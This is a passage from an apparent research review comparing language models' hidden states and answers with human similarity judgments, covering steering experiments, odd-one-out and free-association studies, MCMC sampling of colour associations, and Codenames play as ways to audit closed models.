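| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.82 | 0.82 |
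| **Gemma2-9B** | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The hidden states agreed with people about equally well at every model size, and about as well as a single person agrees with the majority (0.82). The answers of the smallest models were no better than guessing. Invalid replies don't explain this, because they made up only 4% of Qwen-2.5-0.5B's answers and 1% of Llama-3.2-1B's. The small models' hidden states contained the relevant similarities, but the models did not use them to answer.

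This supports using word tasks on large models, because the gap between hidden states and answers had closed at around 7 billion parameters. All eight models in the study by Schiekiera and colleagues were at least that large. But Linhardt and colleagues compared a model's answers and hidden states separately with people's choices, so equal scores don't mean that the two made the same choices. Gemma2-9B's hidden states matched the majority on 82% of triads and its answers on 83%. The two would agree with each other on only 65% of triads if their mismatches never fell on the same triads, and on 71% if their mismatches were unrelated. The published scores don't show how far above 71% the real figure is.

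People disagreed with the hidden states of all 17 pretrained models on several triads, including the choice between "rat" and "meow" for "cat". For "dryer", people chose "lint", but "dishwasher" was closer in the hidden states. For "surfboard", people chose "pier", but "toothbrush" was closer. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association while the models' hidden states more often reflect type, though they warn that a few selected examples prove little. If they are right, a model's answers should match its hidden states better when the task asks which things are of the same kind than when it asks which things go together.

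Reasoning can make a model's answers agree with people more than its hidden states do, reversing the usual pattern. Linhardt and colleagues also tested two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the larger one, the hidden states agreed with people on 71% of triads, while the answers it gave after up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning agreed on 80%. The researchers suggest that a model that can reason at length has less need to keep similarities in an easily readable form. However, both models were built from models with extra training in mathematics, which may also have changed their hidden states. The result is still a reason for caution with closed models that reason before every answer, because their replies may reflect conclusions that the hidden states for the individual words don't contain.

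In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 are. The ratings reflected both numerical distance and the number of digits that differ. For example, 331 is closer in value to 357 than to 231, but it differs from 231 in only one digit. Together, the two distances accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 61% for numerical distance alone and 21% for digit distance alone.

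Marjieh and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and found both distances there too. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating, so the probes may have detected the upcoming rating rather than a stored representation of numbers. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this check on Claude, but Claude's ratings showed the same mixture of distances, so its hidden states probably do too. This inference holds only for patterns that open and closed models share. Collecting a million ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $160.

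### Changing the hidden states

Other researchers have tested for causes by changing hidden states and measuring the effect on the answers. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tried to make models judge similarity by size or by kind. They used 46 roughly round objects, 25 man-made and 21 fruits or vegetables. An orange, for example, is close to a tennis ball in size and to a watermelon in kind. They tested Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion.

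The simplest method was to tell the model in the prompt which kind of similarity to use, or to show it 15 solved examples. The other methods changed a hidden state directly, at the last token before the answer:

- **Task vectors:** The researchers saved the hidden state that the model computed after 14 solved examples and put it into a prompt that contained only the question.
- **Difference in means:** They subtracted the hidden state after examples sorted by kind from the one after examples sorted by size, or the reverse, and added the result to the hidden state for a new question.
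- **Sparse autoencoder features:** They looked for the feature that was most active in prompts about size or kind and added a large amount of it to the hidden state. They did this only for the smaller Gemma model.

After each change, the models answered about 2,400 triads. The researchers used the crowd-kernel method to turn the answers into maps, then used Procrustes alignment to compare these with maps of people's judgments. When the prompt asked only which item was most similar, the models' maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with people's maps of kind and at 0.50 to 0.57 with their maps of size. Telling the models to judge by kind gave correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, while directly changing their hidden states gave 0.26 to 0.66. Prompts also produced more correct answers than the direct changes did, for both size and kind. No method produced size maps that closely resembled people's, and prompts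 had no clear advantage in that comparison.

These results are weak evidence that hidden states have little influence on the answers, because the interventions were crude. Each changed one token at one layer, whereas an instruction can affect the hidden state of every token after it. They also targeted the model's understanding of the task, not the hidden states of the objects. The results show more clearly that prompts matter. Changing a few words in the question produced different maps from the same weights, and a question that doesn't specify the kind of similarity mostly produces a map that groups objects by category.

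In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied what such a change of prompt does inside a model. They gave six language models, three of which also handle images, the same texts or pictures with different questions. For example, they asked "Are there people?" and "How many people?" about 1,000 photographs. The hidden states at the end of the prompt shifted to suit the question, so those for photographs with similar numbers of people moved closer together when the question was about number. This shift was tiny in the early layers and grew with depth.

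Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for the simplest transformation that turns the hidden states for one question into those for the other. Shifting, rotating and evenly resizing the map accounted for much of the difference, but these operations preserve the relative distances between its points, so they could not reproduce the geometry for the new question. That required stretching the map unevenly and mixing its dimensions, much as the matrix M did in the two-layer network. When the researchers put the transformed hidden states back into a model that had received the first question, its answers moved towards those for the second, and they moved further when the transformation included the uneven stretching.

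An auditor's question partly determines how the model's hidden states arrange concepts, and the answers reflect that arrangement. An experimenter who takes a word's hidden states from one prompt and the model's answers from another is therefore comparing two somewhat different arrangements, which limits what a single correlation between the hidden states and the answers can show.

The choice of distance measure may also hide some of the agreement between a model's answers and its hidden states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The weekdays lie on a loop in the hidden states. The probabilities the model gives each possible answer also form a loop, because the model puts a little probability on the days next to the right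 one. Distances measured along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The very high correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. If two curves pass through the same items in the same order, the distances along both grow with every step, so they will correlate strongly even if the curves have little else in common. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also changed the hidden states. When they moved a hidden state along the loop from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They also searched for hidden states that would make the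 answers change smoothly from day to day. The paths they found followed the curve of the natural hidden states more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78.

This is good evidence that the geometry of hidden states affects answers, at least for concepts with a simple order. The 5,000 nouns have no such order, so it is unclear how much a better measure than cosine would raise the correlation of 0.43. The experiment also used the model's exact answer probabilities, not just its text.

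Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, come closest to the causal test that Schiekiera and colleagues proposed, and they included a larger model. They studied 360 words and 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the hidden state of one word in each pair from that of the other, and averaged the results. This gives a direction in the space of hidden states. They then asked the models questions such as whether they associate "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard", and changed the hidden state of "piano" while the model read the question:

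$$w' = w + 0.33\,\lVert w \rVert\,\hat{f}$$

Here w is the hidden state of "piano", ‖w‖ is its length, and f̂ is the direction for another scale, such as beautiful–ugly, scaled to length 1. So the change is a third as long as w.

The geometry of a model's hidden states affects its associations. When the researchers changed a word's hidden states along the direction for one scale, the model's answers about that word on other scales also changed. For example, making "piano" more beautiful could also make it softer. The change was larger when the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions was higher. The researchers did not simply force a particular reply, because they changed only the hidden states of the word and not those at the point where the model gives its answer. The result held for Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters and for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion.

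However, the effects were about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the small one. This was also true of the effect on the scale that the researchers were trying to change, so Kozlowski and Boutyline think that the large model is harder to change this way in general, and doubt that its concepts are more independent. They measured the effects in answer probabilities. A small change in probability alters the word a model writes only when the two options were already close, so someone who saw only the text would have to repeat the question many times to notice the change.

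## Comparing models' answers with people's, and with their own on other tasks

Outsiders can't see a closed model's hidden states, but they can compare its answers on one task with its answers on others. If the model arranges concepts the same way in several tasks, the arrangement probably doesn't come from the wording of any one of them. Researchers have also compared models' arrangements with people's to learn whether models and people organise concepts alike.

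### The same concepts in three tasks

In 2023, Suresh and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers across tasks, using their 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They first made three maps from people's answers. The feature map used feature lists that about 1,000 Dutch speakers in Belgium had written years earlier and four raters had checked. For the triad map, 18 American online workers answered 200 questions each. For the ratings map, ten workers rated all 435 pairs.

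The human maps agreed well despite the differences in language, country and task. Distances on the feature map accounted for 96% of the variation in distances on the triad map and 84% of the variation in those on the rating map. Distances on the triad and rating maps shared 72% of their variation.

GPT-3 then did the same three tasks. The table shows how much of the variation in each human map its own maps accounted for.

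| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's triads | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features** | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| **Triads** | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| **Ratings** | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its two other maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model's conceptual structure, unlike people's, depends on the task used to measure it.

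Their figures support the narrower conclusion that most of the incoherence comes from GPT-3's ratings. GPT-3's triads accounted for 69 to 82% of the variation in the human maps, although the paper's closing section lists them among the answers that did not align well with people's. GPT-3's feature and triad maps shared 72% of their variation, as much as people's triads and ratings did. The human ratings are averages over ten people, while GPT-3 apparently gave each pair a single whole number from 1 to 7. With seven values for 435 pairs, most pairs tie with dozens of others.

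The split between tools and animals probably also raised the human figures, because people's triad answers and ratings showed little structure within either group. No single person is known to have done all three tasks, so the result shows that averages over many people are consistent across tasks, but one person's answers might vary more.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that models lack a conceptual "core". According to some theories of human memory, people draw on a common store of meaning that changes little from task to task. A model's hidden states change with the instructions, so each task may produce its own arrangement of the same words. This would fit Cheng and Kriegeskorte's later results. But part of a hidden state can stay the same even when the rest changes with context. A map made from GPT-3's internal word vectors shared 66% of its variation with the feature map, which suggests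 that the answers and the internal representations had much in common.

The researchers also had some models reason before answering. Reasoning made the models' maps more like people's, but it improved agreement between tasks in only some models.

It is unclear whether newer models are as incoherent across tasks. The later study of 77 models, which involved three of the same researchers, used only triads, so it couldn't compare a model's answers on different tasks. The nearest evidence comes from Schiekiera and colleagues, who tested eight newer models and found that maps from forced choice matched the models' hidden states much better than maps from free association did. The task therefore still affects the map, but this comparison doesn't show how much the two maps from one model differ from each other.

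### Millions of odd-one-out choices

Thirty concepts from two categories can't show much about how a model organises other concepts. A much larger set of human judgments covers the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. Online workers, paid ten cents per 20 choices, saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The researchers collected 5.5 million choices and discarded about 15%, mostly from people who answered too fast or in repetitive patterns. This left 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people.

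Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triads to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-3.5 handled only text, so it received each object's name and a definition, while Gemini received the pictures. The researchers then used SPoSE to fit a 66-dimensional map to each model's choices. They chose 66 to match the human map, after finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions.

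The maps predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's held-out choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's, compared with a third for guessing. Du and colleagues asked each model 1,000 of the questions at least 14 times and estimated that, because the answers varied, no prediction could score above 65.1% for GPT-3.5 or 73.8% for Gemini. These limits are surprisingly low, since answers should have been almost identical at the temperature used, 0.01. Something else must have varied, perhaps the order of the objects or the way the companies ran the models, so auditors can't rely on a low temperature alone to make a closed model's answers stable.

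Most dimensions were easy to name, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related", from the objects that scored highest on them. This was true of 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's. SPoSE favours dimensions that people can name, but that preference alone doesn't explain these results, because the dimensions it found in random data made no sense.

The models' dimensions only partly matched people's. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. That is a low threshold, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, whereas GPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks.

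GPT-3.5 read a general definition of each object, while people saw a picture of a particular red or black one, so the lack of colour dimensions doesn't show that the model knew nothing about colour. When the researchers replaced the definitions with descriptions of the pictures, language models' choices became more like people's.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap across about 4,400 concepts. Models resembled people most on properties that have little to do with the senses, less on sensory properties and least on properties related to movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties. An auditor comparing a closed model with people can therefore expect differences wherever people judge by look or feel.

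Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at photographs. GPT-3.5's map matched the similarities in brain activity about 60% as well as the human map did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. So the likeness to people extends beyond the odd-one-out task, but brain scans can't show whether a map matches the hidden states of the model that produced it.

### Which models resemble people

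Studdiford and colleagues used the THINGS judgments to study what makes a model's map human-like. They tested 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 triads about 128 of the objects, chosen to vary in familiarity, size, and whether they were alive or man-made. The most human-like map, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, explained about half of the variation in the human map (R² = 0.49).

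Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score. The table gives the R² of some models before and after it.

| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 270M** | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.36 | 0.49 |
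| **Falcon 7B** | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Size mattered much less. Larger models scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.45, but the number of parameters had no reliable effect once the researchers took the models' other features into account. One of those features, the number of values in each hidden state, did predict a higher score and tends to grow with size, so the result doesn't mean that a tiny model would do as well as a large one. Among the tuned Gemma 3 models, the one with 27 billion parameters scored barely higher than the one with 4 billion.

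Studdiford and colleagues write that instruction tuning brings models' representations closer to people's. However, they measured only answers, and tuning may mainly have made the models better at answering. Linhardt and colleagues found that the hidden states of very small models agreed with people on triads, even though the models' answers were no better than guessing. Before tuning, a model may likewise arrange concepts much as people do but fail to use that arrangement when answering questions.

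One of the lowest scores supports this explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an R² of 0.087, about the same as a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. The prompt, which allowed only an item's name as the answer, probably didn't suit the model, whose concepts are unlikely to be so disordered. A low score for a closed model could have the same cause.

Later stages of training can change the score again. In four series of models with released intermediate versions, the average R² rose from 0.27 before tuning to 0.33 after training on example answers, and to 0.37 after training on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results then raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.35 to 0.42 but lowered that of OLMo 2 7B from 0.36 to 0.24. With so few models, these differences are only suggestive, but two versions of a closed model could differ in the same way.

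The researchers didn't train models that differed in only one feature, so they can't say which features cause the likeness. The comparison is also limited because people picked the odd one out among pictures, while the models answered anchored questions about words. But the main findings held for 213 emotion words too, so they are less likely to depend on the choice of objects.

Two comparisons suggest that a high score requires few of the abilities that make modern models capable. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, which is far better at difficult tasks. FastText, an older method that can't answer questions at all, also did notably well. Much of what people's and models' maps share may just reflect which words appear in similar contexts.

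### Free associations

People's and models' individual replies have much less in common. Abramski and colleagues built networks from the free associations of people and of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. After cleaning, the data covered 11,545 cues, each with up to 300 replies per network. They linked a cue to a reply if the reply came up at least twice, and removed words that were not in a standard dictionary database. They compared the links between words that appeared in both the human network and a model's.

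| | Different replies to all cues | Human links missing from the model's network | Shared links, as a share of all links in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 116,640 | – | – |
| **Llama 3** | 105,367 | 70% | 13% |
| **Mistral** | 41,369 | 69% | 23% |
| **Claude Haiku** | 15,275 | 84% | 15% |

Part of the difference is due to how varied the replies were. Haiku gave so few different replies that its network would have missed most of the human links even if people also made every link in it. Llama 3 gave almost as many different replies as people did, but its network missed a slightly larger share of the human links than Mistral's did and included many links that people didn't make.

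Mistral often answered with "input", "output" or "association", words that probably came from the prompt rather than from an association with the cue word. Abramski and colleagues found such replies hard to filter out, because "input" is a sensible reply to "feedback" but not to "monkey". An auditor looking for strange associations would have the same problem, and could mistake a word from the prompt for one of the model's own associations.

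The networks nevertheless did about equally well on a test from psychology. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor" than after "doctrine", an effect called semantic priming. To simulate it, Abramski and colleagues gave a starting word in each network some activation, let it spread along the links in proportion to their strength, and measured how much reached the target word. They did this for 50 target words, each with one related and one unrelated starting word. People tended to recognise a target faster when it received more activation in the simulation. The correlation between activation and reaction time was −0.63 for the human network, −0.61 for Llama 3's, −0.62 for Mistral's and −0.66 for Haiku's.

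Haiku's network lacked 84% of the human links, yet it predicted people's reaction times at least as well as the human network did. The test is easy to pass because a network only has to place "nurse" nearer to "doctor" than to "doctrine", and many different networks can do that. The result supports using the data to study broad relations between words, but it doesn't show that people share a particular link in a model's network.

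Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared models' and people's associations to emotional words in Slovene. They asked Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene, for three associations to each of the 20 most positive and 20 most negative cues for which they had human data. The overlap with people's replies was 23% for Claude, 18% for Llama and 14% for GaMS. These percentages correspond to 28, 22 and 17 words out of 120, so the ranking depends on differences of five or six words. Vintar and Javoršek report that overlap between two groups of people is rarely above 40%, which makes the models' scores look less poor.

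The models mostly gave words close in meaning to the cue. For "dangerous", their replies included "risky" and "hazardous", while people's included "man" and "dog". People also made jokes and rhymes, such as the rhyme in the paper's title between the Slovene words for "truth" and "diaper".

The models' replies to negative cues were also more negative than people's. On a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive), people's replies to these cues averaged 0.37, and the models' averaged 0.25 to 0.29. Llama's and Claude's replies to positive cues were slightly more positive than people's (0.78 against 0.73), but GaMS's were not. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that these differences arise because people often reply with opposites and models almost never do. If so, very negative replies reflect how a model plays the game more than how it represents the cue. They also warn that 40 cues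 are too few for general conclusions.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

In all these tasks, the researcher chooses the questions in advance. This works poorly for a property with a huge number of possible values, such as colour, because most random colours have nothing to do with, say, a strawberry. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) instead based each new question on GPT-4's previous answer.

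They described colours with three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. The procedure starts with some colour x and generates a new one, x′, usually by changing x slightly and occasionally by picking one at random. GPT-4 then says which of the two better matches a strawberry. The winner becomes the new starting colour, and the process repeats. It rests on the assumption that GPT-4 chooses the new colour with probability

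$$A(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}$$

where p(x) is how strongly GPT-4 associates colour x with strawberries. Suppose there are only two colours, and the association is twice as strong for red as for pink. GPT-4 then picks red two times out of three, whichever colour is the current one. Over many rounds, red is the current colour twice as often as pink, so the record of winning colours reproduces the strength of the associations. The same holds with thousands of colours, as long as the procedure is as likely to propose a move from x to x′ as the reverse. Statisticians call this technique Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, and psychologists had already used it with people.

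Zhu and colleagues compared MCMC with three other methods for six objects, including chocolate, grass and eggshell. In one, GPT-4 named a colour for the object. In another, it said yes or no to random colours. The third, Gibbs sampling, repeatedly gave it two of a colour's three numbers and had it fill in the missing one. MCMC produced the colours closest to people's for four of the six objects. Asking for a colour directly did best for strawberries, and Gibbs sampling did best for eggshells.

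Even the closest match was far from people's answers. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between GPT-4's MCMC colours and people's ranged from 0.81 for lavender to 0.98 for grass. Part of this distance comes from the measurement. The researchers divided the colours into 1,800 bins but had only 500 rounds in each run, so even two samples of the same associations would have overlapped imperfectly.

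A more basic problem with using people as the standard is that GPT-4's colour associations may really differ from theirs. If they do, a method that makes GPT-4 look more human would be less accurate than one that reveals the difference. A better test would use an open model and check which method best predicts its colour choices in other tasks or what researchers can read from its hidden states.

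The method suits closed models because it needs only choices between two options. But it depends on GPT-4 choosing in proportion to the strength of its associations. If a model picked red over pink every time, pink would never appear in the record, even if the model associated strawberries with pink fairly strongly. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the model picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option. A model that reasons before it answers may settle on the same option almost every time, so its choices would show which association is stronger but not by how much.

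### What likeness to people says about hidden states

Du and colleagues tested two open models, and their results show that a model's likeness to people may reveal little about its hidden states. For 48 of the THINGS objects, they made one similarity matrix from a model's odd-one-out answers and another from the cosines between its internal representations, then compared both with the human matrix.

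| | Answers and people | Hidden states and people | Answers and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| **Qwen2-VL 7B** | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Qwen2-VL, which handles images as well as text, gave answers that were much closer to people's judgments than to the model's own hidden states. Someone who saw only the answers might have taken their correlation of 0.70 with people's judgments as a sign that the model stores concepts much as people do. Du and colleagues conclude that outsiders can use odd-one-out answers to study closed models. That is reasonable for Llama, but Qwen2-VL's answers accounted for only about 14% of the variation in its hidden-state similarities.

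Some of that agreement could also arise just because both the answers and the hidden states resemble people's judgments, for instance in keeping animals apart from tools. An auditor already knows about such distinctions and wants to know what is peculiar to the model. A partial correlation estimates how well the answers (A) and hidden states (H) agree apart from what each shares with people (P):

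$$r_{AH \cdot P} = \frac{r_{AH} - r_{AP}\, r_{HP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AP}^2)(1 - r_{HP}^2)}}$$

With the correlations in the table, this comes to 0.40 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen2-VL. Where Llama's answers differed from people's, its hidden states tended to differ in the same direction. Qwen2-VL showed hardly any such tendency, so although its answers were more like people's, they were a poorer guide to what was unusual about its hidden states. The comparison covers only two small models and 48 objects, and a different layer or a better measure than cosine might give higher figures.

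A model could give human-like answers by predicting what people would say. Zhu and colleagues' prompts even told GPT-4 that it was a participant in a colour judgment task. If a model follows such an instruction well, its answers may not reveal its own unusual associations.

Developers can also train a model to match human judgments. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* trained an image model on the THINGS judgments until it predicted 61.7% of people's choices, close to the limit of 66.7%. It then used that model to train other image models, whose agreement with people rose by 21 to 74%. This training also changed the models' internal representations, so they resembled people in more than their answers. But a high score on THINGS from a model trained this way would reflect practice on similar questions, and its agreement with people might not extend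 to concepts that the training didn't cover. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model has had such training.

How a study obtains a model's choices also matters. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) works out which object is the odd one out from a model's internal representations of the three pictures, without asking the model. Its scores therefore measure how well those representations agree with human judgments, while Studdiford and colleagues' scores measure how well models' answers agree with the same judgments.

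For an auditor, agreement with people is mainly a sign that the model understood the task. If a closed model groups crocodiles with hammers, the auditor should first suspect the prompt. If the model gets ordinary concepts right and differs from people on only a few, those are worth testing again with a different task, since GPT-3's ratings show how misleading one task can be. A difference that appears in both triads and free association is less likely to come from the question's format, though both tasks could still miss an association that the model has learned not to mention.

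## What word games add, and what they confuse

In a word game, a model has to use its associations to win rather than just report them. This might reveal links that direct questions miss. But the model also chooses words to suit its partner and the state of the game, so its moves are harder to interpret than direct answers.

### How Codenames works

Much of the research uses Codenames, a board game from 2015 in which two teams of two share a board of 25 words. One player on each team, the clue-giver, sees a hidden key. The key assigns nine words to the starting team, eight to the other team and seven to neither, and marks one as the "assassin". The clue-giver says one word and a number, such as "keyboard, 2", meaning that two of the team's words are related to "keyboard". The guesser, who can't see the key, then picks words one at a time. After a correct pick, the guesser may continue, up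 to one pick more than the number. A wrong pick ends the turn. The first team to find all its words wins, but a team that picks the assassin loses immediately.

A simple program can give clues using only a table of similarities between words. For each possible clue c, it computes

$$\text{margin}(c) = \min_{t \in T} s(c,t) - \max_{r \in R} s(c,r)$$

where s is the similarity of two words, T is the set of target words and R is the set of words the guesser must avoid. The program then gives the clue with the largest margin. Take a board from an example in Koyyalagunta, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Playing Codenames with Language Graphs and Word Embeddings*, with "piano" and "mouse" as targets, "bison" and "tree" to avoid, and invented similarities:

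| Clue | piano | mouse | bison | tree | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **keyboard** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **music** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **animal** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

"Keyboard" wins because even its weaker target is well ahead of the words to avoid. "Animal" would send the guesser to "bison".

Other rules choose different clues from the same similarities. Koyyalagunta and colleagues add up a clue's similarities to the targets and subtract half of its highest similarity to a word to avoid. This rule scores "keyboard" at 1.05 and "music" at 1.10, so it picks "music", whose strong link to "piano" makes up for a weak one to "mouse". Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) report in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* that language models often give lopsided clues like this. GPT-4o, for example, gave "picnic" for two words when only "plate"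 was a good fit.

### Reading a clue backwards

Suppose an observer knows that the targets are "piano" and "mouse", sees the clue "keyboard" and assumes that the player follows the margin rule. If the margin was positive, "keyboard" must be closer to each target than to "bison" or "tree" in the player's similarities. This one clue implies four comparisons of the kind collected with anchored triads. On a full board, the starting team has 16 words to avoid, so a clue for two targets implies 32 comparisons.

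The clue doesn't show whether "keyboard" is closer to "piano" or to "mouse". It implies that every other clue had a smaller margin, but doesn't show why. "Music" may have had a smaller margin because the player links it too weakly to "mouse" or too strongly to "tree". If every available clue had a negative margin, the player gave the least negative one, and the four comparisons don't follow from that choice.

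The inference also fails if the player doesn't follow the rule. In one of the games that Stephenson and colleagues recorded, Llama 3.1 gave the clue "spark" for two words while "bolt" was the assassin. Llama probably didn't check its clue against the assassin properly, but an observer who assumed it had would conclude that it barely connects "spark" with "bolt".

A more careful observer compares several possible players and asks how likely each was to give the clue. Suppose there are three:

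- **Player A** connects "keyboard" with "mouse" and would give this clue 60% of the time.
- **Player B** doesn't make the connection and would give it 10% of the time.
- **Player C** doesn't make it either, but expects its partner to, and would give the clue 60% of the time.

If all three were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities after the clue are 46% for A, 8% for B and 46% for C. The observer can now nearly rule out B but has learned nothing about A versus C, and further clues of the same kind to the same partner won't help. (With a language model, the difference between A and C is itself blurry, since knowing that others connect two words is a connection of a sort.)

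Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, built programs that make this kind of inference during play. Each program had four sets of word vectors similar to FastText's and updated its estimate of which set its partner was using. The researchers paired the programs with partners whose vectors were not among the four, for 500 games per pairing. The best adaptive clue-giver, which learned from its partner's guesses, won 87% of its games on average. A clue-giver that never adapted won 72%, even when the researchers picked the best one for each partner. The adaptive guessers, which had to learn from clues, won 53% or less, compared with 71% for the best guessers that never adapted.

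Bills and colleagues suggest that guessers learn more slowly because a clue depends on both the hidden key and who gives it. If so, an auditor would learn more about a model's associations from its guesses than from its clues. An auditor who sets up the board knows the key, which removes part of the difficulty, but still has to ask which words each clue was meant for.

### Clues made for someone else

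Koyyalagunta and colleagues showed that a word can be closely related to its targets and still be a poor clue. Their programs chose clues using word vectors and a dictionary-like network of concepts, and people guessed the intended words. Without further adjustment, a program sometimes gave clues such as "djedkare" for "egypt" and "king". Djedkare was an Egyptian ruler, but few people know the name. The researchers therefore penalised rare words and favoured clues whose dictionary definitions fitted the targets. In tests on 60 boards of 20 words, people then found the intended words more often, by up to 103% for some programs.

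The word vectors stayed the same throughout, and the better clues were weaker evidence about them because a clue that most people understand mainly shows what most people associate. "Djedkare" is more informative because it reveals something peculiar to the vectors. A language model trained to be helpful may also favor clues that most people understand, without being told to.

Players sometimes misjudge how their partners will read a clue. For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) collected 794 games of cooperative Codenames between people, along with the players' backgrounds. In one example, the clue-giver said "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the guesser thought of a slip of paper and picked "receipt" and "check". The researchers trained two small language models to predict the players' moves. Adding a player's age, country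 and whether English was their native language raised the better model's score for guesses from 65.0 to 67.3 out of 100. The effect of background on clues is uncertain, because the same information helped one model and made the other worse.

Language models can also play as someone else. In *Communicate to Play* (2024), giving simulated players cultural backgrounds brought their play closer to human data. If an auditor's prompt describes the player or partner, the answers may therefore reflect that person's associations, or the model's idea of them, rather than the model's own.

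A clue also depends on how much risk the player will accept. In the piano example, a cautious player could say "music, 1" to point only to "piano". "Mouse" is no longer a target, but guessing it would do no harm because it belongs to the same team. The margin is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.4 for "keyboard, 2". Choosing "music" would not show that the player also connects "keyboard" with both "piano" and "mouse".

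### Changing partners

Stephenson and colleagues paired language models with copies of themselves and with one another. Each pair played 100 games without an opposing team, trying to find its nine words in as few turns as possible. Winning depended almost entirely on avoiding the assassin. The table shows the percentage of games lost and the average number each clue-giver announced with its clues.

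| Clue-giver | GPT-4o guesses | Gemini 1.5 guesses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet guesses | Llama 3.1 guesses | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 12% | 11% | 13% | 8% | 1.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 16% | 10% | 15% | 17% | 1.5 |
| **Gemini 1.5** | 17% | 14% | 19% | 17% | 1.6 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 30% | 18% | 22% | 21% | 2.0 |

Models playing with their own copies lost 15% of games on average, and mixed pairs lost 17%, which is no clear difference with so few games. The clue-giver's boldness mattered more. Llama, the most cautious, lost 11% of its games, and Claude, the boldest, lost 23%. When two teams competed, boldness helped, and Claude went from the worst average score of the four models to the best win rate. Neither result shows that one model's associations are better than another's.

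Programs based on word vectors, by contrast, never lost when both players used the same vectors, but lost 22 to 24% of their games when one used Word2Vec and the other GloVe, two older sets of word vectors. These programs choose clues purely from the similarities in their own vectors, so they do worse when their partner's vectors differ. Language models might be less affected because their associations are more alike, or because each chooses clues that would suit almost any partner, but win rates can't distinguish these explanations.

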